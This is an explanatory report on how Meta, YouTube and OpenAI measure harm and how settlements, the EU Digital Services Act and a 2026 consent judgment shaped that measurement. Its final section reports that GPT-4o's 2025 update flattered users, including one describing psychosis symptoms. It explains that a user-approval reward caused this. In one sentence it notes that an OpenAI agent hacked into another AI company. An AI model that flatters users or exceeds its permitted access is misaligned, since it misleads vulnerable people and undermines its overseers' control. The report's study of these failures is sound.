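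| Gap within | Target share of advertisements | September to December 2023 | May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by sex | 90.2% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| 5% by sex | 78.3% | 83.8% | 86.3% |
| 10% by race | 80.1% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| 5% by race | 56.8% | 58.8% | 64.0% |

Meta also met the slightly higher targets for advertisements with more than 1,000 views, but about one in six housing advertisements had a racial gap above 10% in the summer of 2024.

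The margins in late 2023 were narrow, only 1.2 percentage points for the 10% limit on race. This might be because of how the parties set the targets. Under the settlement, Meta reported to the government every month on how VRS was performing while preparing to propose its own targets, so it had good reason to propose targets it already knew it could meet.

Guidehouse recalculated Meta's results from totals that Meta had supplied and got the same figures to the first decimal place. This recalculation did not check the totals themselves. While following up on Guidehouse's tests with artificial data, Meta found that a fault in its software often made it sample too few people. Guidehouse worked out that the fault could not have lifted Meta above the targets.

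Meta would not be fined automatically for missing its targets, but it would have to explain why it missed them and how it would fix the problem. After two failures in a row, the parties could start a dispute process, which might end with a judge imposing a remedy.

### What the targets leave out

For *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues tested VRS without Meta's help. One of them, Aleksandra Korolova, had also worked on the 2019 experiment. They ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements for a day each, budgeting $20 for each advertisement. In each pair, they declared one as housing, which switched VRS on, and left the other undeclared. To avoid breaking housing rules, they used advertisements for other things, such as golf and hair products.

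In all 18 pairs that measured race, the racial gap was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. Imana and colleagues couldn't see Meta's eligible audience, so they estimated it from the average audience of the advertisements that had VRS on, which made those advertisements likely to look close to the target. The better evidence is that VRS produced similar audiences for advertisements as different as those for golf and hair products.

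With VRS on, the same budget also reached about 10% fewer people, and reaching each thousand people cost about 12% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement. A gap can shrink because the group that was ahead sees an advertisement less, even if the other group doesn't see it more. The settlement's targets don't prevent this, because they don't measure how many people an advertisement reaches.

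They also count views rather than people. If Meta showed an ad for a flat once each to 100 men and 100 times to the same woman, men and women would have equal numbers of views, and the measured gap could be zero. *2025 07 02 VRS Explainer* by Upturn (2025), an American group that campaigns on technology and civil rights, describes the same weakness.

The targets also give large and small advertisements equal weight. Meta can let 19% of those with more than 1,000 views exceed the 10% limit on race. Using data on nearly 33,000 political advertisements, Imana and colleagues calculated that if the exceptions were the largest 19%, they would account for 79% of all views. There is no evidence that Meta chose its exceptions this way, but the targets would allow it.

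The researchers also tried a simpler method: they split a $20 budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women and ran a separate campaign for each group. This usually reached more people in every group than VRS did. Landlords can't target people by race, but Meta could divide the budget for them. So the extra cost that advertisers pay under VRS seems to come from Meta's design.

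### The same system without a legal target

Meta said in 2022 that it would also use the new system for employment and credit, which the settlement didn't cover. Imana and colleagues tested this by running the hair-product advertisement under each label, three times with different audiences:

| How they declared the advertisement | Share of views by Black users |
|---|---|
| Not in a special category | 60 to 65% |
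| Employment or credit | 55 to 60% |
| Housing | 43 to 44% |

VRS made a large difference under the label with a legal target but only a small one under the labels that had no such target. This is an unusually direct comparison between a binding metric and a voluntary one, because the company, the software and the advertisement were the same. But it rests on one advertisement and a handful of small campaigns, and Meta might have had other reasons for a looser setting under the other labels. Meta doesn't publish targets for employment and credit, so outsiders can't tell whether the small difference there counts as a failure.

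Court oversight of the housing system was due to end on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced what happened next. ConductAtlas's archive of Meta's policies shows that advertisers still had to declare special categories in August 2026, but Meta could have kept that rule to restrict targeting even if it had switched off or relaxed VRS. By then nobody was required to check the system, unless the parties had extended the agreement. The Justice Department's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists only five reviewer's reports, about half the number the full term required.

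### What pushed each company to act

Meta's metric is the stronger of the two in almost every respect:

| | YouTube's metrics | Meta's housing metric |
|---|---|---|
| Who defined it | YouTube | Meta and the Justice Department |
| What has to happen if it gets worse | Nothing | An explanation, then possibly a court order |
| Who checks it | Nobody with a formal role | A reviewer paid by Meta, using Meta's data |
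| How long it lasts | As long as YouTube wants | Until June 2026, then as long as Meta wants |

YouTube's system still has one advantage in scope, since it applies to recommendations of every kind, while the housing metric covers a single type of advertisement in one country.

The documents make clear that the settlement caused Meta's change, because it ordered the company to build VRS. Peter Romer-Friedman, a lawyer who had brought several cases against Facebook, told ProPublica that removing algorithmic bias had never been "a question of feasibility", only "a question of will". He was not neutral, but the timing supports his claim. More than three years passed between the charge of discrimination and the settlement, and Meta then had VRS running in about six months.

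How much the research contributed is less clear. The housing department filed its complaint before the 2019 experiment and issued its charge a few days before the paper became public, so the paper probably didn't start the case. ProPublica's reporting more likely did, because the company had faced complaints about discriminatory advertising since 2016. The paper may have made the claim about delivery easier to defend.

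YouTube's motives are harder to establish. It began tracking views of rule-breaking videos internally in the year advertisers left, so their departure is a plausible cause. It is a less plausible cause of the borderline system, because the advertisers objected to where their advertisements appeared, and YouTube could have fixed that by removing advertising from the videos. Press reports about recommendations were closer to the 2019 change in both timing and subject. The academic audits can't have prompted that change, because it came before Ribeiro and colleagues released their first draft that August.

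YouTube may also have expected the change to make up for any losses it caused, as its demotion of tabloid-style videos had. Cunningham and colleagues list user retention, advertisers, regulators, app stores, the media and ethics among platforms' reasons for caring about quality. Any of these could have mattered at YouTube. The strongest sign that outside pressure mattered is that the company rejected Zunger's proposal before the public criticism and adopted something very similar after it.

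## Whether disclosure laws and court orders change what is measured

The housing settlement gave Meta a harm metric and a target for one type of advertisement. Most legal duties on platforms are broader and let the company decide more for itself. The European Union requires the largest platforms to assess the harm they might do and publish a report on it. An American court order of August 2026 requires Meta to change particular features for teenagers. Neither requirement limits how much harm a new ranking algorithm may cause, so both can affect launch tests only indirectly.

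### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA) in 2022. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies have to assess four kinds of "systemic risk" once a year: illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, damage to elections and public debate, and damage to public health and to minors, including their mental well-being. They then have to reduce the risks they find through "effective" measures, such as changing a recommender or a default setting.

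A company must also assess a new feature before release if the feature is likely to have a critical impact on any of these risks. This is the closest the DSA comes to requiring a harm test before launch. In April 2024 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission suspected that TikTok had launched the app in France and Spain without first assessing the risks. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and agreed that August to withdraw them from the EU permanently. But the Commission acted after the launch, so the case doesn't show that TikTok's own tests would have prevented it.

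Every year the platforms must also pay an independent auditor to check whether they have complied with the law. If the auditor finds problems, the platform has a month to adopt the recommended fixes or explain why it won't.

The DSA doesn't specify which metrics an assessment should contain. A company could report that a safety tool reduced late-night use by a fifth in an A/B test, or only that the tool exists.

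### What the first assessments contained

Companies have mostly chosen to describe their tools. Chapman and Steinberg of the Knight-Georgetown Institute found that the first two years of assessments concentrated on harmful posts and user behaviour, paid less attention to product design, and gave no metrics for judging whether safety measures worked. Civil society groups had made a similar complaint about the first round.

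The platforms released their second round, or in some cases their third, in November 2025. TikTok's contained more statistics than its previous one. For instance, it reported that 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered out hashtags or keywords. Chapman and Steinberg point out that nobody can tell from this number whether the filters work. A reader would need to know how many people had tried to avoid a topic, and how much of it they still saw afterwards.

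Meta reported that Facebook had removed 6.8 million pieces of content about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders in the first quarter of 2025, and had found 98.9% of them itself. Like Facebook's old hate-speech statistics, these figures leave out the posts that Meta missed. A more useful comparison appears in an internal presentation quoted in American court filings, in which the prevalence of bullying, self-injury and violent content was more than twice as high for teenagers as for the average user.

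### Figures the companies had but did not report

The American lawsuits made it possible to compare what the companies told the public in Europe with what their staff knew. Chapman and Steinberg did this for Meta and TikTok in February 2026. In July, Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk II*, did the same for Snap and YouTube. They repeatedly found that a company had presented a tool to Europeans as a safeguard without reporting how many people used it:

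| Company | Safeguard in its EU assessment | Internal figure |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Parental supervision through Family Center | 0.38% of young American Instagram users enrolled in March 2025, and 0.15% of minors on Facebook |
| Meta | Controls over what the feed recommends | 0.029% of Instagram users pressed "Not Interested" between November 2023 and April 2024 |
| TikTok | Screen-time tools | 0.62% of minors had turned on videos telling them to take a break |
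| Snap | Parental supervision through Family Center | 0.33% of teenagers enrolled |
| YouTube | Family Link, a set of parental controls | 15% of parents had heard of it in 2022 |

The comparison is imperfect because most of the internal figures concern Americans, some are old or undated, and many come from plaintiffs' lawyers or their expert witnesses. European teenagers might use these tools more, but such low adoption limits how much good a tool can do. If supervision halved the number of bad experiences for the 0.38% of teenagers enrolled in it, bad experiences among all teenagers would fall by about 0.2%.

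Adoption figures can also overstate the benefit. In an undated TikTok study, 91% of the people shown a break video watched it for less than five seconds. A count of everyone who had turned the videos on would therefore include many people who never took a break.

Snap's assessment mentions Family Center more than 40 times. According to internal messages, the aim for the first version "was to have a feature we can point regulators, interested parents, and press to". Another document called it "extremely hard to find in the app". If Snap built Family Center partly to show regulators, a rule that lets companies list their tools may have encouraged Snap to build it without checking that anybody used it.

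Meta's assessments also omit data on the harm itself. They acknowledge that account recommendations could "connect bad actors to minors" and describe "specialized tooling" to prevent this. According to internal statistics cited by the plaintiffs, Instagram recommended adult groomers to nearly 2 million minors in three months of 2023, and 22% of recommendations led to a request to follow the account. If that rate applies to these recommendations, minors sent at least 440,000 such requests. Meta could have repeated this measurement of one feature's harm every quarter to show whether its tooling was working.

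Meta's assessments also contain little about notifications as a cause of excessive use. According to an internal Instagram presentation, notifications triggered a third of teenagers' sessions between midnight and 4 a.m. Snap's assessment leaves out Streaks, which count how many days in a row two people have sent each other pictures and reset to zero if either misses a day. According to one of Snap's engineering documents, the "end result" was "a compulsive behavioral pattern", and 47% of those with a Streak were under 17.

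As early as 2019, YouTube had a wide range of figures, including that about 7% of teenagers watched after midnight on school nights and that 30% of young users surveyed said YouTube had cut into their sleep. It could have published newer versions of both in its EU assessment, next to the bedtime reminders that are supposed to help. YouTube does report the violative view rate there, so it has no general objection to giving regulators a harm metric.

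### A limit on harm in Meta's ranking tests

The lawsuits also produced evidence that Meta had a harm guardrail for at least some launches. Plaintiffs quote technical documentation that allowed a change to the ranking algorithm to worsen safety by up to 0.24% for teenagers, but only 0.1% for the general population. Chapman and Steinberg infer that Meta tolerated more harm to teenagers than to everyone else.

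The difference may have a statistical reason. A test includes fewer teenagers than users of all ages, so the estimate for teenagers is noisier and more likely to fail a strict guardrail by chance. Chance error shrinks with the square root of the number of people. If teenagers made up about 17% of the users in a test, and varied about as much as other users, their estimate would be 2.4 times as noisy, which is the ratio between the two limits.

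Even if this is the reason, Meta set the looser limit for the group that was already seeing more harmful content. It could have kept the limit at 0.1% for both groups by testing nearly six times as many teenagers or running the tests for longer. The quoted passage also doesn't show how Meta measured safety or whether managers waived the limit.

These two numbers are more useful for judging launches than anything in the published assessments that Chapman and Steinberg describe, but the public learned of them from a lawsuit in another country. A regulator who had the numbers could ask how many changes exceeded the limit in the past year and what Meta did with each.

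### Whether disclosure teaches companies to measure less

If an internal study can end up in court or with a regulator, a company may decide not to run it. Meta's lawyers restricted some research after the 2021 leak. Snap's record shows how little a large company can know about harm to its users. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, testified that Snap employed no full-time mental health researchers and relied on outside experts. Its head of user research said that studying addiction or anxiety "isn't anything that [the company has] ever done". A former product manager described work on mental health there as volunteer work.

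Disclosure rules can't have caused Snap's lack of research into harm, because the company had apparently never done any before the DSA took effect. Snap still faces hundreds of lawsuits despite not having this research, and the plaintiffs use its absence against the company.

In December 2021, Snap identified 43 million users who might be under 13, the minimum age, and deleted 2,430 underage accounts. At that monthly rate, removing all 43 million accounts would have taken more than 1,400 years. Snap had considered a waiting period to stop children who were refused an account from trying again with a different birthday, but rejected it because of the effect on user growth.

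In a more recent example, YouTube's EU assessment lists break and bedtime reminders, on by default for under-18s, among its protections. In an internal document about goals for 2025, staff wrote that they didn't know whether the reminders worked and "haven't looked too deeply". YouTube knew much more about autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. Autoplay raised total watch time by 4% when it launched in 2015, and executives called it the most impactful launch in the company's history. YouTube could have tested the reminders just as easily by switching them off for a random group of teenagers and comparing how late teenagers with and without them stayed up watching.

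A disclosure rule can encourage or discourage measurement, depending on how the regulator treats missing results. Suppose a company suspects that a study would find its reminders useless. If the regulator penalises a bad result but ignores a missing one, the company is better off without the study. If the regulator assumes that a safeguard doesn't work until the company shows that it does, the study can only help. The word "effective" in the DSA would allow the Commission to take the second approach.

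Redactions also weaken disclosure. Snap's assessment is in some respects the most specific of the four. In it, Snap reports that it measured the prevalence of self-harm content in 2023 and 2025 and that it tracks how long minors spend on each feature. But Snap blacked out the results in the public version, so parents and researchers can't use them, though regulators may be able to.

### European findings on addictive design

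The Commission has begun to treat a weak assessment as a violation in itself. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the DSA, and it also objected to the company's risk assessment and safeguards. The Commission thought that infinite scroll, which keeps loading new videos as the user swipes, could push people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them.

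TikTok could be fined up to 6% of the worldwide turnover of its parent company, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped for revenue of as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion. Like lost advertising revenue, a fine is a financial cost that a company can consider when deciding how much screen time to give up.

The Commission opened formal proceedings against Snap in March over child protection. In July it reached preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram, covered in Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (2026) reports that Meta would have to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face fines of up to $12 billion. In November the Commission turned to TikTok's recommendations, as Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful'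 feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports.

A company can respond to preliminary findings or offer changes before the Commission makes a final decision. The demands are also mainly about features, so a platform that removed infinite scroll would comply on that point even if its engineers still judged every other change by time spent.

### The August 2026 consent judgment against Meta

The American states also asked mainly for different features. On 26 August 2026, in the second week of the Oakland trial, Meta and the states filed a consent judgment, a settlement that becomes a court order once a judge enters it. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) said it still needed court approval, and ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture* reported that a federal judge entered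 it the same day.

Fortune (2026) lists the main changes for users under 18:

- a default limit of two hours a day
- no access from midnight to 6 a.m.
- silent notifications in school hours
- no visible like counts
- a ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery or extreme make-up

Meta also has to get better at working out who is under 18. Meta (2026) says that teenagers can't turn the daily limits off.

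Making the limit compulsory largely solves the problem of adoption. Fewer than 1% of teenagers turned on the optional tools in Chapman and Steinberg's comparison, whereas a compulsory limit should apply to nearly everyone Meta recognises as a teenager. Meta also can't reject the limit in a launch review. It has to keep the night-time block even if an A/B test shows that the block reduces time spent by 10%.

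Meta's obligations last for ten years, and an independent auditor will check its compliance for the first five. The auditor first draws up a work plan that sets the methods and metrics for the review, and can demand raw data from Meta. This puts the auditor in a stronger position than Guidehouse, which relied on Meta's totals in the housing case. Meta has to produce a plan to correct any failure the auditor finds. The full reports are confidential, and the public gets summaries.

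### Checking that a feature works and checking that it helps

The Wisconsin Department of Justice told the public that the auditor and a committee of states would regularly assess the "implementation and efficacy" of the features. Under the judgment, however, the auditor's job is only to assess whether Meta has put the required features in place, not whether they reduce harm to teenagers.

The difference could be large. Imagine 1,000 teenagers who each spend three hours a day on Instagram. The new limit should save them 1,000 hours a day in total. But if 200 have accounts that give an adult's age, so that the limit never applies to them, and another 300 spend the lost hour on TikTok, only 500 hours are saved. An auditor who tested the limit on accounts that Meta had identified as belonging to teenagers would find that it worked every time, even if all 800 of those teenagers spent the lost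 hour on TikTok.

Meta expects something like this too. It says the protections will be "truly effective" only if TikTok and YouTube also adopt them, and calls on both to do so. Meta has a commercial interest in its competitors facing the same limits, but the claim is plausible. Meta could test it by surveying teenagers about their sleep and total screen time before and after the change.

ComplexDiscovery reports that one part of the judgment does set numerical standards, for how accurate Meta's age checks must be. Every other protection depends on these checks, since a night-time block can't help a 14-year-old whom Meta believes to be 25. In exchange for the standards, the states gave up child-privacy claims over the data Meta needs for its model that detects users under 13.

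The judgment also leaves the personalised feed as the default. A teenager will spend at most two hours a day on it, but Meta will still choose the posts and test ranking changes by its own criteria. A new ranking that raised exposure to eating-disorder content by 5% within those two hours could pass an audit of every required feature. The Center for Digital Democracy objected in the title of its response that the settlement reached the features and "not the engine".

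The auditor's work plan sets the metrics, so it could close part of the gap by including survey answers about bullying or unwanted messages, which Meta already knows how to collect. The states would probably have to press for this, and Meta could reply that the judgment doesn't require it.

### New Mexico's order and other reactions

New Mexico took its own case against Meta to a jury, which found in March 2026 that the company had broken state consumer protection law by failing to protect children from predators. The state then obtained a separate court order. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune that the multistate settlement was weaker than what his state had won.

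The larger group of states did better, at least on auditing. New Mexico couldn't get comparable means of enforcement into its order, according to *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* (Swift, 2026). Swift reports that Meta whistleblowers and others considered the auditor a key part of the settlement, though nobody thought the provision perfect. Torrez may still be right about other terms, but the history of opt-in tools and unpublished figures suggests that even a strict order needs someone with access to the company's data to check compliance.

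Child safety groups and privacy groups wanted different things from the settlement. In *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), the privacy organisation EPIC credits years of pressure from families and campaigners but says more is needed to deal with the "abusive underlying data practices" behind the harm. The legal scholar Clay Calvert is less troubled by the gaps. In *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026), he notes that both sides give something up in any settlement and that advocacy groups are rarely satisfied. This fairly explains why the states accepted a narrower audit than their press release implied, but it doesn't show whether such an audit can detect harm.

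Chapman and Steinberg finished both reports before the settlement. They want companies to publish how many people use each safeguard and what it changes, broken down by age. For heavy use, they suggest combining surveys with records of behaviour, such as the share of teenagers who are active after midnight. Meta and YouTube already collect both internally, so the main drawback of publishing the results would be the reaction to them.

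### What would show that the duties changed launches

The required features may well reduce harm. They apply to 17-year-olds but not to 18-year-olds, who are otherwise very similar, so comparing the two groups is a fairly simple way to find out. If reports of lost sleep fell among 17-year-olds and stayed the same among 18-year-olds, the features would be the likely reason.

Showing that a legal duty had changed launch decisions would require a dated record of a product change that raised engagement, worsened a harm metric, and was dropped or altered for that reason. The DSA could allow a comparison because it applies only in the EU. If Meta shipped a new ranking in the United States but held it back in the EU after its risk assessment found more bullying, the law would have caused the difference. A delay in the EU would prove little by itself, since companies also postpone launches there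 because of privacy and competition law.

A single case could be an exception, so the auditor or the Commission would ideally count every case. Suppose that in a year before the new duties, Meta tested 200 ranking changes, found that 20 exposed teenagers to more bullying than its limit allowed, and shipped 18 of those anyway. If it tested 200 changes in a later year, again found 20 over the limit, and shipped only 3 of them, the duties would probably have worked. If it found only 5, the ranking might have become safer, or teams might have stopped measuring bullying in most of their tests. To tell which, the auditor would also need to know how many of the later 200 tests measured bullying.

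## ChatGPT's flattering update of 2025 and the tests added after it

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the chatbot praised almost anything they told it. Researchers call this sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear rather than what is true or useful. A week after the release, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained in unusual detail how the update had passed the company's tests.

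Most of what outsiders know about the launch comes from that post. The *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval.

### The review stages in April 2025

OpenAI put each candidate model through four main kinds of check:

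| Stage | What staff looked at | Could it block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | OpenAI doesn't say so |
| Spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt to experienced staff who used it | No, managers weighed the testers' opinions |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers about suicide and health | Yes |
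| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two answers, usage | OpenAI doesn't say so |

OpenAI also checked whether its most capable models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and had people inside and outside the company try to make them misbehave. It tested models for deception and for hallucination (making up facts), but used those results more to track progress than to block launches. The tests that could block a launch were mainly designed to catch people misusing the model, so a chatbot that harmed a well-meaning user by agreeing with them could pass.

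### How a reward for pleasing users tipped the balance

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, several reward signals score the answer, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

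The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added more recent data. OpenAI had tested changes like these separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how harmless changes can combine badly. Suppose a user asks about a bad business idea, and the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5. The thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. OpenAI gives the thumbs signal 40% of the weight, so the frank answer scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 and the flattering one 0.66. Now suppose that another change, such as better memory, makes flattery more personal and raises its main score to 0.6:

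| Changes to training | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Thumbs signal only | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Better memory only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Either change alone leaves the model frank, but the two together make it flattering. A test would reveal the problem only if it measured flattery in the model with both changes.

The person who rates an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is usually the person who asked the question. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested that this is probably where sycophancy comes from, according to *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025).

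OpenAI had trained on users' preferences before, according to a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article reposted in Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Staff trained the original GPT-4o partly on which of two answers users preferred, using comparisons that ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. This barely improved the model's scores in science or reasoning, but people liked the model far more than staff had expected. One person who worked on it described the rise in daily active users as "a 'wow' bump". Some staff warned that relying too heavily on such signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates.

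### How the update passed

For the April update, engineers made many versions of the model and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH stood out in the A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Its behaviour also generally looked good in offline tests.

According to OpenAI, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the hands-on testing. But if the employees are right, staff had identified the problem before the launch, and OpenAI's post makes the warning sound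 vaguer than it was.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although it had published rules instructing the model not to be sycophantic. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance and how models mirror their users, but this work wasn't yet part of the review. Managers therefore had only a few people's impressions to weigh against favourable numbers. They relied on the numbers, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

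OpenAI's rival Anthropic had already developed a test for flattery in 2022, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists its questions among those that anyone can use. The brief also describes a 2023 Anthropic study based on 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanoes make mountains. Models trained to predict human preferences often favoured a convincing answer that confirmed the misconception over a correct one.

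Anthropic's test might have missed some of HH's flattery, because a question about whether somebody's business idea is brilliant may have no right answer to mark against, unlike a question about mountains. The test would still have given the doubters a number to compare with the A/B results.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Other answers were more dangerous. Georgetown Law cites a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT congratulated the user for "speaking your truth".

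By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback didn't remove the whole problem. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people therefore went on using a model that Altman considered too flattering.

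### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement released during the rollback, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The full post-mortem made more specific commitments:

- to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as launch-blocking, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only a rough measure or testers' judgment
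- to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, and to improve offline and A/B tests generally
- to give more weight to spot checks
- to let volunteers try some models before release
- to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations

The promise to block launches is the most important of these, because it would have reversed the April decision to launch. It lets OpenAI block a model over poor results on behaviour, even without a precise metric and even if users like the model. But OpenAI did not say what score would stop a launch, or name anyone outside the company who would check.

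### Sycophancy scores and the tests GPT-5 had not faced

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with GPT-5, gives sycophancy scores on a fixed set of realistic messages, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and its slower "thinking" version 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 for free users and 75% less common for paying ones.

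OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. A model trained this way might learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the score detects. The A/B result is somewhat reassuring because it comes from real conversations, but OpenAI probably measured sycophancy there using a similar definition.

GPT-5's launch tests still had a large gap. The company hadn't finished its tests for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, or for delusions, psychosis and mania. It built them that autumn from conversations that its models had handled badly, and then ran them on the August model as well. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the share of answers that didn't break its rules:

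| Test | GPT-5, 15 August | GPT-5, 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |

These are deliberately hard cases, so 27.3% doesn't mean the August model mishandled most conversations with distressed people. But OpenAI released the model three months after promising to block launches over behaviour, and wrote the tests on which the model did badly only after the launch. The company already had a self-harm test before the launch, and the August model did much better on it.

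### How many users showed signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, estimates how many users show signs of trouble in a given week:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Out of 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

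The groups overlap, and the figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since many people with such symptoms would use a popular chatbot anyway. The estimates are also uncertain, because a system that looks for very rare conversations flags many harmless ones, and even the clinicians who judged the model's answers agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

OpenAI said in the same post that it would add the tests for emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies to its standard testing before each release. It also said the October update had cut the share of answers that fell short of its guidelines by 65 to 80%.

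### Slightly lower scores that did not stop GPT-5.1

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI advertised as more conversational, did slightly worse than the October model on the new tests for both mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI released the model on 12 November anyway and said it would keep investigating.

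The A/B results suggested a slight improvement on mental health and a decline on emotional reliance, neither with much statistical confidence. The new model still scored better than the August one on both offline tests. A manager could reasonably have judged the decline too small to stop a launch. But OpenAI published no limit in advance, so outsiders can't tell whether the model stayed within one or managers waived it.

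OpenAI reported better results for later models. It said GPT-5.2 scored higher on tests covering self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. By September 2026 OpenAI had a separate emotional-reliance test for users under 18, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better on it than its predecessor. OpenAI also warns in the card that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, because the tests keep changing. The 0.052 figure from August 2025 is therefore a poor baseline for judging today's models.

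OpenAI now explicitly requires models to pass some behaviour tests before launch. Astra had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions and permissions, before staff could use it widely inside the company. OpenAI tightened its controls after one of its agents hacked into another AI company in July 2026.

### Pressure to raise daily use

While OpenAI was adding these tests, its managers were trying to increase ChatGPT's use. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". According to four employees, he wrote that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

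In December Altman declared a "code red" and asked staff in a memo to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had contributed to the April failure. The *Journal* reported that he thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach. A spokeswoman told the newspaper that balancing user feedback with expert review and extensive testing lets OpenAI make ChatGPT warmer without making it too agreeable.

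The company had reason to worry, because many users found GPT-5 cold and said they had lost a friend. Altman restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Flattery, unlike clickbait, may therefore be one of the harms that make people return to a product. The evidence is weak, though, because Google released popular new products in the same months, and people may have left ChatGPT for those.

### What made OpenAI add the tests

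Public complaints are the clearest cause of the rollback, since they arrived within two days and OpenAI had approved the same model despite its testers' doubts. The complaints probably also sped up work on the sycophancy tests, which had already started. OpenAI's main conclusion from the episode was that it needed these tests urgently.

The tests for mental distress have a longer history. In March 2025 Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. OpenAI had also studied emotional attachment with researchers at MIT, through a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long experiment with 981 people. The heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average. Heavy use could harm people, or lonely people could use ChatGPT more, but the result was a good reason to look further. In June the head of safety systems, Johannes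 Heidecke, presented his team's work on vulnerable users to colleagues, and some told him about relatives and friends who had had difficult experiences.

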